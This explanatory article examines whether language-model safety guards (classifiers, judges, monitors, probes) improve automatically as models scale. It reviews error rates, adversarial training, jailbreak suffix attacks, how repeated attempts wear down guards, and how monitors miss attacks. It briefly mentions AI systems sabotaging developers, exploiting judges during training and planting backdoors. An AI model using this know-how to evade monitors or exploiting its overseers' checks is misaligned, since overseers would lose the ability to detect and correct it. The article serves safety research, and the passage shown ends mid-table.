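# Do safety mechanisms built from language models improve automatically as capabilities grow?

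## What the safety mechanisms are and what automatic improvement would mean

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its core is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic steps whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During pretraining, developers feed the network enormous amounts of text and adjust the parameters until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). They then fine-tune the network by training it on smaller sets of chosen examples, so that it answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Developers made ChatGPT and Claude this way. Such models now also work as agents that run code, browse the web and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

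A model's scale is its size and the amount of data and computing power used to train it. Its capability is how well it performs on tasks in general, which researchers usually measure with benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). Greater scale has generally brought greater capability, though better training methods also raise capability.

Developers put checks around a model because fine-tuning does not make it refuse every harmful request, and because an agent can do damage that nobody asked for. They build many of these checks from language models, since a check has to read free text and code, which simple keyword filters handle badly. Here, a guard is any component built from a language model whose job is to check another model, and the guarded model is the model it checks. The question is whether guards get better simply because the language models behind them become more capable,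 or only when developers work on them. If guards improve automatically, oversight might keep pace with AI progress with little extra work; otherwise, someone has to improve the guards again for every generation of models.

### The kinds of guard

A safety classifier labels a piece of text, usually as "safe" or "unsafe". Developers typically make one by fine-tuning a general language model on labelled examples. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports that Meta built the first Llama Guard from its 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the third from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, while WildGuard was built from a model made by Mistral. The main reason to expect automatic improvement is that each classifier inherits its base model's grasp of language.

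Safety classifiers can check the user's request before the guarded model answers, or check the answer. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that does both and also returns one or more of 14 categories of harm. It has a separate label for refusals, which it marks as safe because declining a dangerous request does no harm. A classifier that reads only the answer can fail, because some disguised answers look innocent without the request. To address this, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, describes an "exchange classifier" that follows the answer as the guarded model produces it and reads each new part together with the request.

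A judge takes an output and a set of written criteria and returns a grade, a verdict or a preference between two answers. Often it needs no training of its own, and developers simply give a general language model a page of instructions. One judge in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the predecessor of the Anthropic work, receives an answer, a list of topics that a full answer would cover and a minimum number of topics. It then checks how many of the topics the answer addresses, whether the answer shows technical understanding and whether it offers concrete steps. The researchers used it to decide whether people who attacked the system had extracted something harmful. Judges mostly work away from live conversations, in evaluations or in training, where the guarded model learns to maximise their scores. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites agreement of over 80% between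 strong judges and human preferences on general chat tasks, but also a tendency of judges to favour text that they generated themselves.

A monitor reviews an agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both, as Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out on its way to an answer. The monitor returns a flag or a suspicion score, which the surrounding system can use to block the action or call in a person. In the tests of *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors that read the reasoning did better than monitors that saw only the actions. This advantage depends on models continuing to reason in words that reflect what they are doing, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies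 and institutes, warns that it may not last.

A probe reads no text at all. While a language model processes a token, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, its activations, and these carry information about what the text means. A probe is a small classifier that takes in the activations and returns a score for each token. In the simplest version, which Cunningham and colleagues take as their starting point, the score at token *t* is

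σ(*w* · *a*ₜ + *b*)

where *a*ₜ is the list of activations at that token, *w* and *b* are weights that the probe learns from labelled examples, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The Anthropic team also averaged the probe's raw scores over a window of neighbouring tokens during training, so that one odd token would not condemn a whole answer. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probing began as a way for researchers to find out what information a model holds and where, and only later became a safety tool.

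Probes can check every token with little extra computation, because they reuse what the guarded model has already computed. Used alone, however, they are less accurate than a full language model reading the text, as *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) notes, and developers often pair the two. Developers can give a classifier a stronger base model without changing the guarded model, but a probe gets richer activations to read only when the guarded model changes. Developers then have to fit the probe again, because the new model's activations mean different things.

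Real systems combine these components. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes checking the company's internal agents first with probes, then with a model-based reviewer, then with an investigative agent, and finally with people.

### Misses, false alarms and rare harms

Guards make two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that a guard lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Most guards give each item a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold the developer picks. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones, so a drop in the miss rate is evidence of a better guard only if the false alarm rate has not risen. Cunningham and colleagues handled this by tuning each guard to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, before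 comparing how well the guards resisted attack.

Suppose 100 out of a million conversations are harmful, and a guard misses 5% of the harmful ones and falsely flags 1% of the rest. It correctly flags 95 harmful conversations and wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its flags are correct.

The general formula for the share of correct flags, which statisticians call precision, is

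precision = *πs* / (*πs* + (1 − *π*)*q*)

where *π* is the base rate (the share of items that are harmful), *s* is the share of harmful items that the guard catches and *q* is the false alarm rate. In the example *π* is 0.0001, and this small number dominates everything else. A guard that caught all 100 harmful conversations would still be right in fewer than 1 flag in 100, because the 9,999 false alarms would remain. Cutting false alarms tenfold, to 0.1%, would lift precision to almost 9%. For half of the flags to be right, the guard has to flag harmful items (1 − *π*)/*π* times as often as harmless ones. At a base rate of 1% that ratio is 99, as *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) works out for tools that predict violent crime. At 1 in 10,000 it is 9,999, and the guard in the example reaches 95.

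Language models run into this problem in practice. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested them on the related task of finding false references in scientific papers. If 2% of references are false, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flags are correct. Two DeepSeek models caught at least 89% of the false references but had even lower precision, because they also flagged so many correct ones. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) used language models to judge whether other models' answers contained hidden manipulation. GPT-4.1's precision collapsed when only 5% of the answers did.

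The severity of the problem depends on what the guard is meant to detect. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) puts malicious requests at roughly 8% of real use. At that base rate, the guard from the example would be right in about 89% of its flags if its two error rates stayed the same. Requests for help with a biological weapon are presumably far rarer than malicious requests in general, and agents that sabotage their developers are hopefully far rarer too. Developers cope partly by arranging guards in stages, so that a classifier that needs little compute passes suspicious items to a better one instead of refusing them outright. The final system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of real traffic, which would be about 500 flags per million conversations.

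A developer can count flags directly. Misses are harder to count because nobody has a list of the harmful items that went unnoticed, so developers estimate the miss rate on examples they already know to be harmful. AISI did this for a monitor that looked for cheating in its tests of AI models, and treated the monitor's counts of cheating as a lower bound. The estimated miss rate depends heavily on the choice of examples. In AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on the method that generated them.

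### Hostile inputs and adversarial training

Robustness is how well a system holds up on inputs that someone chose to make it fail. It differs from accuracy on randomly sampled inputs because an attacker searches for inputs that work and keeps using them. A guard that misses 5% of ordinary harmful requests may miss nearly all of the requests that an attacker settles on after a thousand tries. The most serious result of such a search is a universal jailbreak, an attack that gets past a model's safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests.

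Researchers measure robustness with the attack success rate, which they calculate in two ways. Suppose a classifier correctly flags 90 of 100 harmful requests. An attacker then rewrites all 100, and the classifier misses 45 of the 90 it had flagged, along with the 10 it had already missed. The attack success rate is 50% when calculated over the previously correct cases and 55% over all attempts. The gap is wider for weak classifiers, so in a study that counts all attempts, a larger model can look more robust than a smaller one merely because it made fewer mistakes before the attack.

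The standard method for raising robustness is adversarial training. Developers attack the guard, collect the inputs that fool it, label them correctly and train the guard on them, then repeat the process on the new version. Ordinary training minimises the average error over the training examples, while adversarial training minimises the average of the worst error an attacker can cause by altering each example within a set of allowed changes. Nobody can search every possible change to a text, so developers approximate the worst case with whatever attack they have. The guard may then learn to resist that attack but remain vulnerable to others. The method also takes extra computing power because every round needs fresh attacks.

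### Four questions inside one

A guard can improve in one respect but stay the same or get worse in another, so asking whether it improves means asking four separate questions.

1. Does the guard become more accurate on ordinary inputs? The measure is its miss rate at a fixed false alarm rate, on items that nobody designed to fool it.

2. Does the guard become more robust to hostile inputs? Here the measure is the attack success rate, for attackers who have a stated amount of effort and knowledge of the system.

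3. Do the guard's errors become more independent of the guarded model's errors? Suppose that a model answers 10 of 100 questions wrongly, and that a judge, answering the same questions itself, would also get 10 wrong. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, they overlap on about one question, and the judge is in a position to catch the other nine. If both models hold the same ten false beliefs, the judge approves all ten wrong answers, with exactly the same accuracy as before. The danger is a practical one, since monitors are often built from the developer's own models, as monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, point out.

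4. Does the guard keep up with a guarded model that is improving too? A guard may do better every year on a fixed test and still fall behind if the guarded model gets better at hiding what it does, or simply produces work that is harder to check. Part of this depends on the guarded model's monitorability, the degree to which one can detect its misbehaviour from what it does and writes. Taylor and colleagues report that many of the properties behind monitorability are weakening in recent models, and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) expects reasoning to become harder to monitor with further scaling.

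The first three questions have a close precedent in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), which divides judge reliability into accuracy, robustness to biases such as favoring longer answers, and independence of errors. It also considers whether others can audit the procedure. But independence there means independence between judges on a panel. The overlap between a judge and the model whose work it grades is a separate quantity that matters more for oversight.

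### What counts as automatic

A guard improves automatically if greater scale or capability makes it better without work aimed at safety. The cleanest test is to replace only the underlying language model while keeping the judge's instructions, or the classifier's training examples and the rule for setting its threshold, the same. Any resulting gain is automatic, even though someone had to run the fine-tuning again. Gains are not automatic if they come from adversarial training, newly collected attacks, a better arrangement of classifiers or a stricter threshold.

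Some cases fall between automatic improvement and deliberate safety work. The Anthropic classifiers learn from synthetic examples written by language models. If a more capable model writes better examples from the same instructions, the gain comes from capability. If the developers tell the model to imitate an attack they discovered last month, they are doing safety work, and a more capable model only makes that work easier.

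Developers almost never perform the clean swap when they release a product. OpenAI reports in the system card for GPT-5.6, the safety document released with the model, that its new cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. But the release also included a more capable model, safety training, new activation classifiers and a deliberately more cautious policy, which OpenAI says can get in the way of harmless users. The tenfold figure reflects all of these changes, and a stricter threshold alone could account for a good part of it.

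Cunningham and colleagues' work has the same difficulty in a milder form. Between two of the systems they tested, they replaced a classifier based on Claude Haiku 3.5 with one based on the newer Claude Haiku 4.5. They also added a first stage that uses less compute and changed both the questions and the rewards for the people who attacked the system. The comparison therefore cannot isolate the newer base model's contribution, though this is not a flaw in the research, which aimed to build a better safeguard.

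Changing only the base model would still not isolate the effect of capability. The base models are already fine-tuned, and developers usually give each generation more safety training along with more capability. A classifier or judge built from a newer model can therefore benefit from safety work already done by that model's developers, and the gain looks automatic from outside. To separate the effects of capability and safety training, researchers need models that differ in size and as little else as possible, such as families trained on the same data with the same recipe.

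## Theoretical arguments for and against automatic improvement

The simplest argument for automatic improvement is that a guard cannot flag a request it does not understand. If someone asks for help with a poison in a rare language, a simple cipher or specialist vocabulary, a guard built from a weak model may not detect the harm, while the guarded model understands the request and answers it. Building the guard from a more capable model closes such gaps without any safety work. For ordinary inputs, this argument is hard to dispute.

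The first argument does not cover a safety mechanism working at the limit of its ability, such as a judge that grades the newest model. For that case, optimists argue that checking a piece of work takes less ability than producing it.

### Is checking easier than producing?

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike (2022) gave "evaluation is easier than generation" as one of five reasons for optimism. Leike led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, and the company planned to have AI systems do much of the work of aligning their successors while people checked the results with help from other AI systems. If the principle holds, people with this help have an advantage over "similarly smart AI generators". The same reasoning applies to a guard and a guarded model of equal capability. The guard would have the easier task, so each generation of models could supply a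 good enough guard for itself.

Computer science has a formal version of the principle. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives Sudoku as an everyday example. Solving a puzzle takes many trials, but checking a filled grid takes one pass over its 9 rows, 9 columns and 9 boxes. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems outside P, but nobody has proved it.

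The difference comes from search, because a generator has to find a good candidate among a vast number, while a verifier has to assess only one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone with a verifier can turn it into a generator by proposing candidates and testing them until one passes, so the gap between the two is the computation the search requires. If the verifier judges quality only approximately, selecting with it raises the expected quality but doesn't guarantee that the selected candidate is good.

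Leike argued that the principle also holds far from mathematics. For example, spectators can tell who is winning a match without being able to play at that level, and buyers can compare phones that they couldn't build. His best numbers come from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference that had separate committees review the same papers. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet the committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would already agree on 62.5%. Agreement also shows only that reviewers share standards, and they may share blind spots too.

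In language models, the advantage of checking over producing varies with the task. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had models write step-by-step solutions to very hard mathematical problems and then check their own steps. Every model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. This is a fairly low bar, because a checker that approved every step would match the share written correctly. Checking saves less search when the difficulty lies in knowing a fact. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an experiment on the model Qwen-2 that found no advantage for checking on factual questions, and work on other tasks in which models were better at producing than at checking.

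### Questions without a quick check

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects that the comparison with NP covers only problems whose solutions are quick to check, because NP is defined that way. The comparison therefore shows only that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation", he writes in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. His counterexample is a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. Such a program is easy to write, but no algorithm can determine for every possible program whether it halts. A commenter added the simpler example of multiplying two large primes. This takes a moment, but someone who sees only the product has to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors.

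Leike had himself listed exceptions. It is easier to write your signature than to tell whether a squiggle is your signature, and easier to encrypt a picture of a dog than to tell whether scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog. He considered these cases unrepresentative, so the dispute is over whether safety questions resemble them.

Many of the questions a guard must answer are about absence, such as whether code is free of backdoors or a plan is free of hidden purposes. If the code has a backdoor, pointing to it quickly proves the code unsafe. If it has none, the checker usually has no comparable proof and must rule out every place where a backdoor could be. Problems in which every "no" has a quick proof belong to a class called co-NP, and one of Wentworth's commenters called the search for hidden messages in a plan "more co-NPish than NP-ish". A guard has to find any flaw itself,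 so it must do the search, which is the hard part that the principle left to the generator. A more capable guard will search better, but it no longer has this advantage over a guarded model that has also become more capable.

Defenders of the principle have two replies. The first is to divide the work. Telling whether a program has a security hole may be very hard, but confirming a correct report of one is usually easy, so one model can look for holes while another model or a person checks the reports. Another commenter correctly answered that holes may remain no matter how many reports are confirmed, but a good searcher still leaves fewer of them.

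This reply also requires models to report the flaws they can detect. Leike describes OpenAI experiments in which people found 50% more flaws in answers when a model wrote critiques for them. The researchers also measured the gap between the flaws a model could recognise and those it mentioned in its critiques. The gap was small, but it did not shrink as models grew, which Leike found worrying. If that pattern holds for guards, scale alone will not make them report more of what they notice.

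The second reply puts the burden of proof on the generator. Someone who multiplies two primes can reveal them, so that checking takes one multiplication and two quick tests that the factors are prime. Similarly, a programmer can keep a program simple enough for a reader to see why it halts. An audience member at Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023) pointed out that cryptographers have designed digital signatures this way, making them hard to forge without the secret key but possible for anyone to verify. Leike thinks people should reject any AI-written work that lacks evidence they can check, even though some of it would be good.

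Rejecting whatever cannot be verified as safe works better for some guards than for others. A monitor can reject code that is too tangled to review, and the agent can write it again. But if a safety classifier refused every chemistry question that came without proof that it was innocent, its false alarm rate would approach 100%.

Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) names the ease of verification as the main difference between Wentworth's views and those of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. If solutions are generally easy to verify, people can safely delegate a great deal of work to AI. But verifying a solution can be easier than producing it and still be too hard for the guard. Checking a design might take a tenth of the skill needed to create it, and the guard might lack even that much.

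Leike, now at Anthropic, has become more optimistic about alignment in general, but progress on this problem is not the main reason. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he reports that his team's oversight research focused for much of 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", where success has no crisp measure, but that the team made little progress on them. He also says that supervising models whose actions people can no longer understand is an unsolved problem.

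### Average performance and the worst case

Leike qualifies his principle by warning that "adversarially constructed inputs may be a lot harder to evaluate than non-adversarial ones". His examples include programs that play Go better than any human but lose to simple exploits. He also describes a malicious AI system that plants a backdoor in a new model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who did not know this was possible would find nothing wrong in the training code.

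More capable models learn more about typical text, which lowers the average error of a guard built from them. But attackers look for the inputs a guard handles worst, and a lower average error doesn't necessarily mean a lower error on those inputs. Greater capability may still make the inputs that fool a guard rarer and more time-consuming to find, but this would not make the guard immune.

The everyday examples of easy checking mostly come from settings that tolerate misses. In the debate under Wentworth's post, one participant argued that almost nobody would feel competent to review papers if missing an error meant a death sentence. Another replied that nobody would then feel competent to write papers either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a "meaningful probability of being caught". Who is right depends on the harm. A good chance of detection may be enough for an agent that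 cuts corners, because its developers can retrain it once they catch it, but it is not enough for instructions that help someone build a biological weapon, because a single miss may lead to disaster.

A guard can face adversarial pressure even when nobody is malicious. If a judge's scores serve as the reward in training, the guarded model learns whatever raises them, including how to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) therefore requires a verifier to be accurate, require little compute and stay robust under optimisation. The problem is milder without such training. In the paper's simulation, a verifier whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality selected the candidate it scored highest out of 4,096, and achieved 50.2% of the gain from a perfect verifier. When a verifier's mistakes are random across candidates, improving it brings a proportional benefit.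 But the paper also cites experiments by Gao and colleagues that trained a model against a fixed judge. The judge's scores kept rising while true quality peaked and then fell.

Some authors keep the two cases apart for this reason. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, first considers how to evaluate work by AI systems that are not working against people, and treats adversarial systems separately. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) observes that more capable models have also become better aligned on several measures, but that adversarial robustness remains unsolved and the alignment gains have not kept up with the rising stakes.

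### How repeated attempts wear down a guard

An attacker can also simply try again. Suppose that each attempt slips past a guard with probability *p*, and that the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one does not affect the others. The guard stops a single attempt with probability 1 − *p* and stops all of *n* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

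1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.1% and 1,000 attempts, this comes to 63%.

| Chance per attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If a guard lets through 1 in 1,000 attempts, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A guard ten times better cuts that chance to about 10%, but the attacker can bring it back to 63% by making ten times as many attempts. When the chance *p* that each attempt succeeds is small, the result over *n* attempts depends almost entirely on *np*, because the chance that they all fail, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, is close to *e*^(−*np*). To hold the attacker to a 1% chance over 1,000 attempts, the guard would have to let through only about 1 in 100,000. Capability growth can also help the attacker if it lets a program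 write and send the attempts that a person used to write by hand.

Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula can overstate or understate an attacker's chances. Sending the same text a thousand times to a guard that always returns the same score amounts to one attempt. An attacker who learns from each refusal does better than the formula predicts, because *p* rises between attempts. The choice of attack method matters even more. AISI's monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of attacks, depending on how they were generated. At those rates, the probability that at least one of ten independent attempts gets through is 2% at the low end and 93% at the high end.

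Developers can also limit *n*. If they close an account at its first flagged request, an attacker needs a new account after every failure. This makes the system safer without improving the guard, but harmless users lose their accounts whenever the guard raises a false alarm.

A monitor has an advantage when an attacker has to evade it at several steps. Suppose an agent needs five steps to carry out a harmful plan, and the monitor has a 23% chance of missing each one. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses all five is 0.23⁵, or about 0.06%. A monitor with a mediocre miss rate can therefore protect well against a long plan if one alarm is enough to stop it, but poorly against a harm that takes a single answer.

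### The limit on judges at the frontier

Developers use judges to measure how good or how safe a new model is, because expert labels are slow and expensive. However, the new model may be better than the judge. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 10 more. If the judge marks every answer that differs from its own as wrong, A scores 95 and B, the better model, scores 90, because a model loses a point for each question that it gets right and the judge gets wrong.

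Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this reversal always happens when the models are strictly better than the judge in this way. The ranking also changed considerably in a less clear-cut case, when they had Llama 3 70B, with an accuracy of 79%, grade the ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. A judge that agrees with experts 85% of the time can still score one model up to 15 points too high and another up to 15 points too low, so only a true difference of more than 30 points guarantees the right order.

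The standard remedy is debiasing. Developers have the judge score a large number of answers, have experts label a small random sample of them, and use the sample to estimate how far off the judge is:

estimate = judge's average score + average of (true score − judge's score) on the labelled sample

A refined version gives the judge less weight when its scores carry little information. With unlimited judge scores, *n* expert labels are then worth as much as

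*n* / (1 − *ρ*²)

labels without a judge, where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. Dorner and colleagues first prove that no other unbiased method can do better. Their main theorem then shows that *ρ*² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the truth at least half of the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. The labels are then worth at most twice their number, so the judge saves at most half of them.

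The theorem assumes that every answer is either right or wrong, that the judge marks it as one or the other, that the experts' sample is random, and that nobody knows the judge's error rates in advance. A related result covers judges that return probabilities, but only for the standard debiasing method. Comparing the judge with the model also makes most sense when judging the task is about as hard as doing it.

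An example shows why the limit holds. Suppose that a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and that the judge also makes 100 mistakes. In the best case for the evaluator, the judge catches all 100 wrong answers and makes all its mistakes by rejecting right ones. It then rejects 200 answers, of which exactly half are wrong. Without the judge, the true score is 1 with probability 0.9, so its variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With the judge's verdict, the variance is zero for accepted answers and 0.25 for rejected ones, which are a fifth of the total, so the average is 0.05. The evaluator therefore needs 0.05/0.09, or 56%, of the labels. Measuring the model's accuracy with a standard error of one percentage point takes 900 labels without the judge and 500 with it, however many answers the judge scores. If the model and the judge stay equally accurate as they approach 100%, the share of labels needed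 in this best case falls towards one half but never reaches it.

In practice, judges save less. Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible saving from real scores on MMLU and the chat benchmark MT-Bench. With right-or-wrong verdicts, the saving reached a factor of two only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. The saving stayed below two even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B.

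The limit is higher when the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model it evaluates. A judge that makes half as many mistakes can make each label worth up to four, and one that makes a tenth as many, up to twenty. The limit depends on the ratio of the two error rates, so it stays the same if both models halve their errors. Capability growth therefore reduces the number of labels needed to evaluate last year's model, but not necessarily this year's.

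The theorem does not cover every case. For some tasks, checking an answer may be easier than producing one, as it was for the models in *Hard2Verify*. Developers may have plenty of data to train a specialised judge, or may choose which answers to label instead of sampling at random. Outside knowledge about the judge would also help, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's rates of true and false positives into the estimate. But wrong assumptions about a judge can do harm. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that correcting for text length made it harder to identify the best summaries in a collection where human raters scored longer ones higher.

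The limit also concerns how many labels are needed to measure an average, which is a different task from catching individual failures. In the example, the judge saved fewer than half of the labels, but it would be excellent at catching failures, because an expert who read only the 200 answers it rejected would find all 100 wrong ones.

### What experiments have to settle

These arguments do not determine the quantities on which the answer depends. The formula for repeated attempts requires a value for *p*, and how *p* changes as a guard's base model grows cannot be derived from theory, nor can whether a larger guard takes more effort to attack. The limit on judges depends on relative error rates that have to be measured for each task. Multiplying the miss rates of two guards gives the chance that both fail only if their errors are independent, which has to be tested on real models. Whether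 oversight still works when both sides improve is also an empirical question, even when overseer and overseen are modeled with chess-style ratings.

The effect of scale on *p* is the easiest of these to isolate. Researchers can attack classifiers that differ only in size with equal effort and compare how often the attacks succeed.

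## Controlled experiments on classifiers of different sizes

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) turned language models of many sizes into classifiers, attacked them all with the same methods and recorded how often an attack changed a correct classification into a wrong one.

The researchers chose classification because it makes a successful attack easy to define. A classifier's label is either right or wrong, whereas a person or a judge has to decide whether an attacked chatbot's answer is harmful enough to count. Classification also suits small models. Even a model with 7.6 million parameters did well on most of the tasks before any attack, so the researchers could compare models whose sizes spanned three orders of magnitude.

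### How the experiment isolates size

Most of the results come from Pythia, a family of ten language models built for this kind of study. Its developers trained every model on the same 300 billion tokens of text with the same procedure, so the models differ in little besides size, which is almost never true of product releases. Howe and colleagues replaced each model's last layer with one that outputs a label, producing classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They then trained each classifier on 20,000 examples of its task.

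They repeated part of the work on Qwen2.5, a stronger and newer model family, using models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. This comparison is less well controlled because the developers have not released the training data, and Howe and colleagues estimate that the smallest model was trained on more text than the larger ones.

There were six classification tasks:

- Spam: is an email spam?
- IMDB: is a film review positive?
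- Helpful: in which of two conversations is the assistant more helpful?
- Harmless: in which of two conversations is the assistant more harmless?
- PasswordMatch: do two passwords match?
- WordLength: which of two words is longer?

The Helpful and Harmless tasks resemble the work of a judge. They were by far the hardest, and no model reached 75% accuracy on them. A seventh task, StrongREJECT, tested whether Qwen2.5 chat models would still refuse harmful requests under attack, with GPT-4o judging the answers.

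The three attacks, RandomToken, GCG and BEAST, each add a short string of tokens to the end of the text. This doesn't change the correct label, because a spam email with ten odd words at the end is still spam. Howe and colleagues calculated the attack success rate only over examples that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack, so that its ordinary mistakes weren't counted as successful attacks.

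### Size without adversarial training

Size helped a great deal on film reviews, where the GCG attack overturned almost all of the smallest Pythia model's correct classifications but fewer than 20% of the largest model's. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On the word-length task, accuracy on ordinary examples rose from about 88% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest, but with no visible gain in robustness, so higher accuracy did not indicate that a model was harder to fool.

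The trend was even weaker for Qwen2.5. Larger models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam, and the result for helpfulness was unclear. The narrower range of model sizes partly explains this. Howe and colleagues also suspect that Qwen2.5's enormous training set, much of it written by larger models, reduced the differences between sizes.

Chance explains some of the noise. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, which reports the project's first results, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) started fine-tuning from slightly different points near the end of Pythia's pretraining and also varied the random seed. These changes could affect robustness more than a twofold difference in model size, and sometimes more than a tenfold one. Training apparently settles on one of many solutions that are about equally accurate on ordinary inputs, and only some of them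 happen to be robust. If a developer upgrades a guard to a model twice as large, whether it becomes more robust therefore depends partly on chance.

The attacker's side was much more regular. If *ρ* is the attack success rate and *κ* is the compute spent on the attack, the results roughly follow

log(*ρ* / (1 − *ρ*)) = *a* log *κ* + *b*

where *a* and *b* depend on the model and task. When *ρ* is small, this means that *ρ* grows in proportion to *κ*ᵃ. With *a* = 1, doubling the compute would double the success rate, and with *a* = 0.5 it would raise it by about 41%. Larger models often had a smaller *a*, so extra effort gained the attacker less, but there were exceptions. In no case did the success rate stop rising at some safe level as the attacker spent more.

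StrongREJECT was the only task with a consistent trend, with each Qwen2.5 model more robust than the next smaller one. Howe and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which the chat models had received and the classifiers had not. Their other experiments show that larger models learn more from each attacked example, so the same safety training could make a larger model more robust. This explanation is plausible but untested, since nobody outside the company that developed the models knows exactly how the training differed between sizes. The smallest model also refused only 56% of the harmful requests before any attack, compared with 98% for the largest, so many of its refusals may have been borderline and easy for a weak attack to reverse.

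An older study fits the same explanation. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues red-teamed language models of up to 52 billion parameters, deliberately trying to make them misbehave. According to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), models trained with human feedback became harder to red-team as they grew, while the others showed no trend. With only three sizes, this was suggestive at best. Still, both studies point to safety training being more effective in larger models, and neither shows that size can replace it.

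The clearest evidence that size alone helps comes from a milder kind of interference, wrong labels in the prompt. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) asked 21 pretrained models to classify texts as safe or unsafe after seeing a few labelled examples, with up to half of the labels flipped. Models with greater capacity tolerated more wrong labels, whether or not they had learned to follow instructions. Models that scored below 70% with correct labels had almost no tolerance. This result matters for guards that learn their task from examples in a prompt, but flipping labels is different from searching for the input that a particular model handles worst.

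### What adversarial training adds

Howe and colleagues then put the classifiers through adversarial training. In each round, they added 200 newly attacked examples to a growing pool, then trained the classifier on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the original data, at most 800 of them attacked. They made the attacks stronger each round because an attack of fixed strength soon stopped working. The largest models went through 5 rounds and the smallest through 60, which kept the total compute roughly similar.

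Adversarial training cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or improved. An attack that used 0.0001% of a model's pretraining compute had succeeded half of the time against the Pythia spam classifiers, but it succeeded less than 10% of the time after adversarial training that used only 0.001% of pretraining compute.

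Larger models needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer attacked examples, to reach the same robustness, but each round took so much more computation that they needed more compute overall. A larger model therefore has the advantage when examples are scarce because people have to invent the attacks by hand, while a smaller model has the advantage in compute when a program generates them. Large and small models also improved at similar rates, so a large model that started ahead kept its lead but didn't extend it.

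Canale reanalysed the Pythia data and found that the adversarial training compute required to push attack success below 10% grew as *N*^0.60, where *N* is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times larger would then need about four times as much adversarial training. Since pretraining compute in the Pythia family grows in proportion to size, adversarial training's share of the compute budget would fall to about 40% of its previous value with each tenfold increase in size.

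This is good news for developers, but it covers only one model family and one kind of attack, and the training recipe varied with size. Canale also proves that extrapolating from small models can give an exponent that is too low for large ones. If the total effort is a sum of parts that each grow as a different power of *N*, the slow-growing parts can dominate in small models, but the fastest-growing part eventually dominates in large ones.

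### Attacks that the training did not include

A real guard also faces attacks that its developers did not train it on. Howe and colleagues tested several kinds of mismatch.

| Attack used in training | Attack used in the test | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | A longer run of GCG | Robustness carried over at every size |
| GCG | BEAST, a weaker attack | Robustness carried over at every size |
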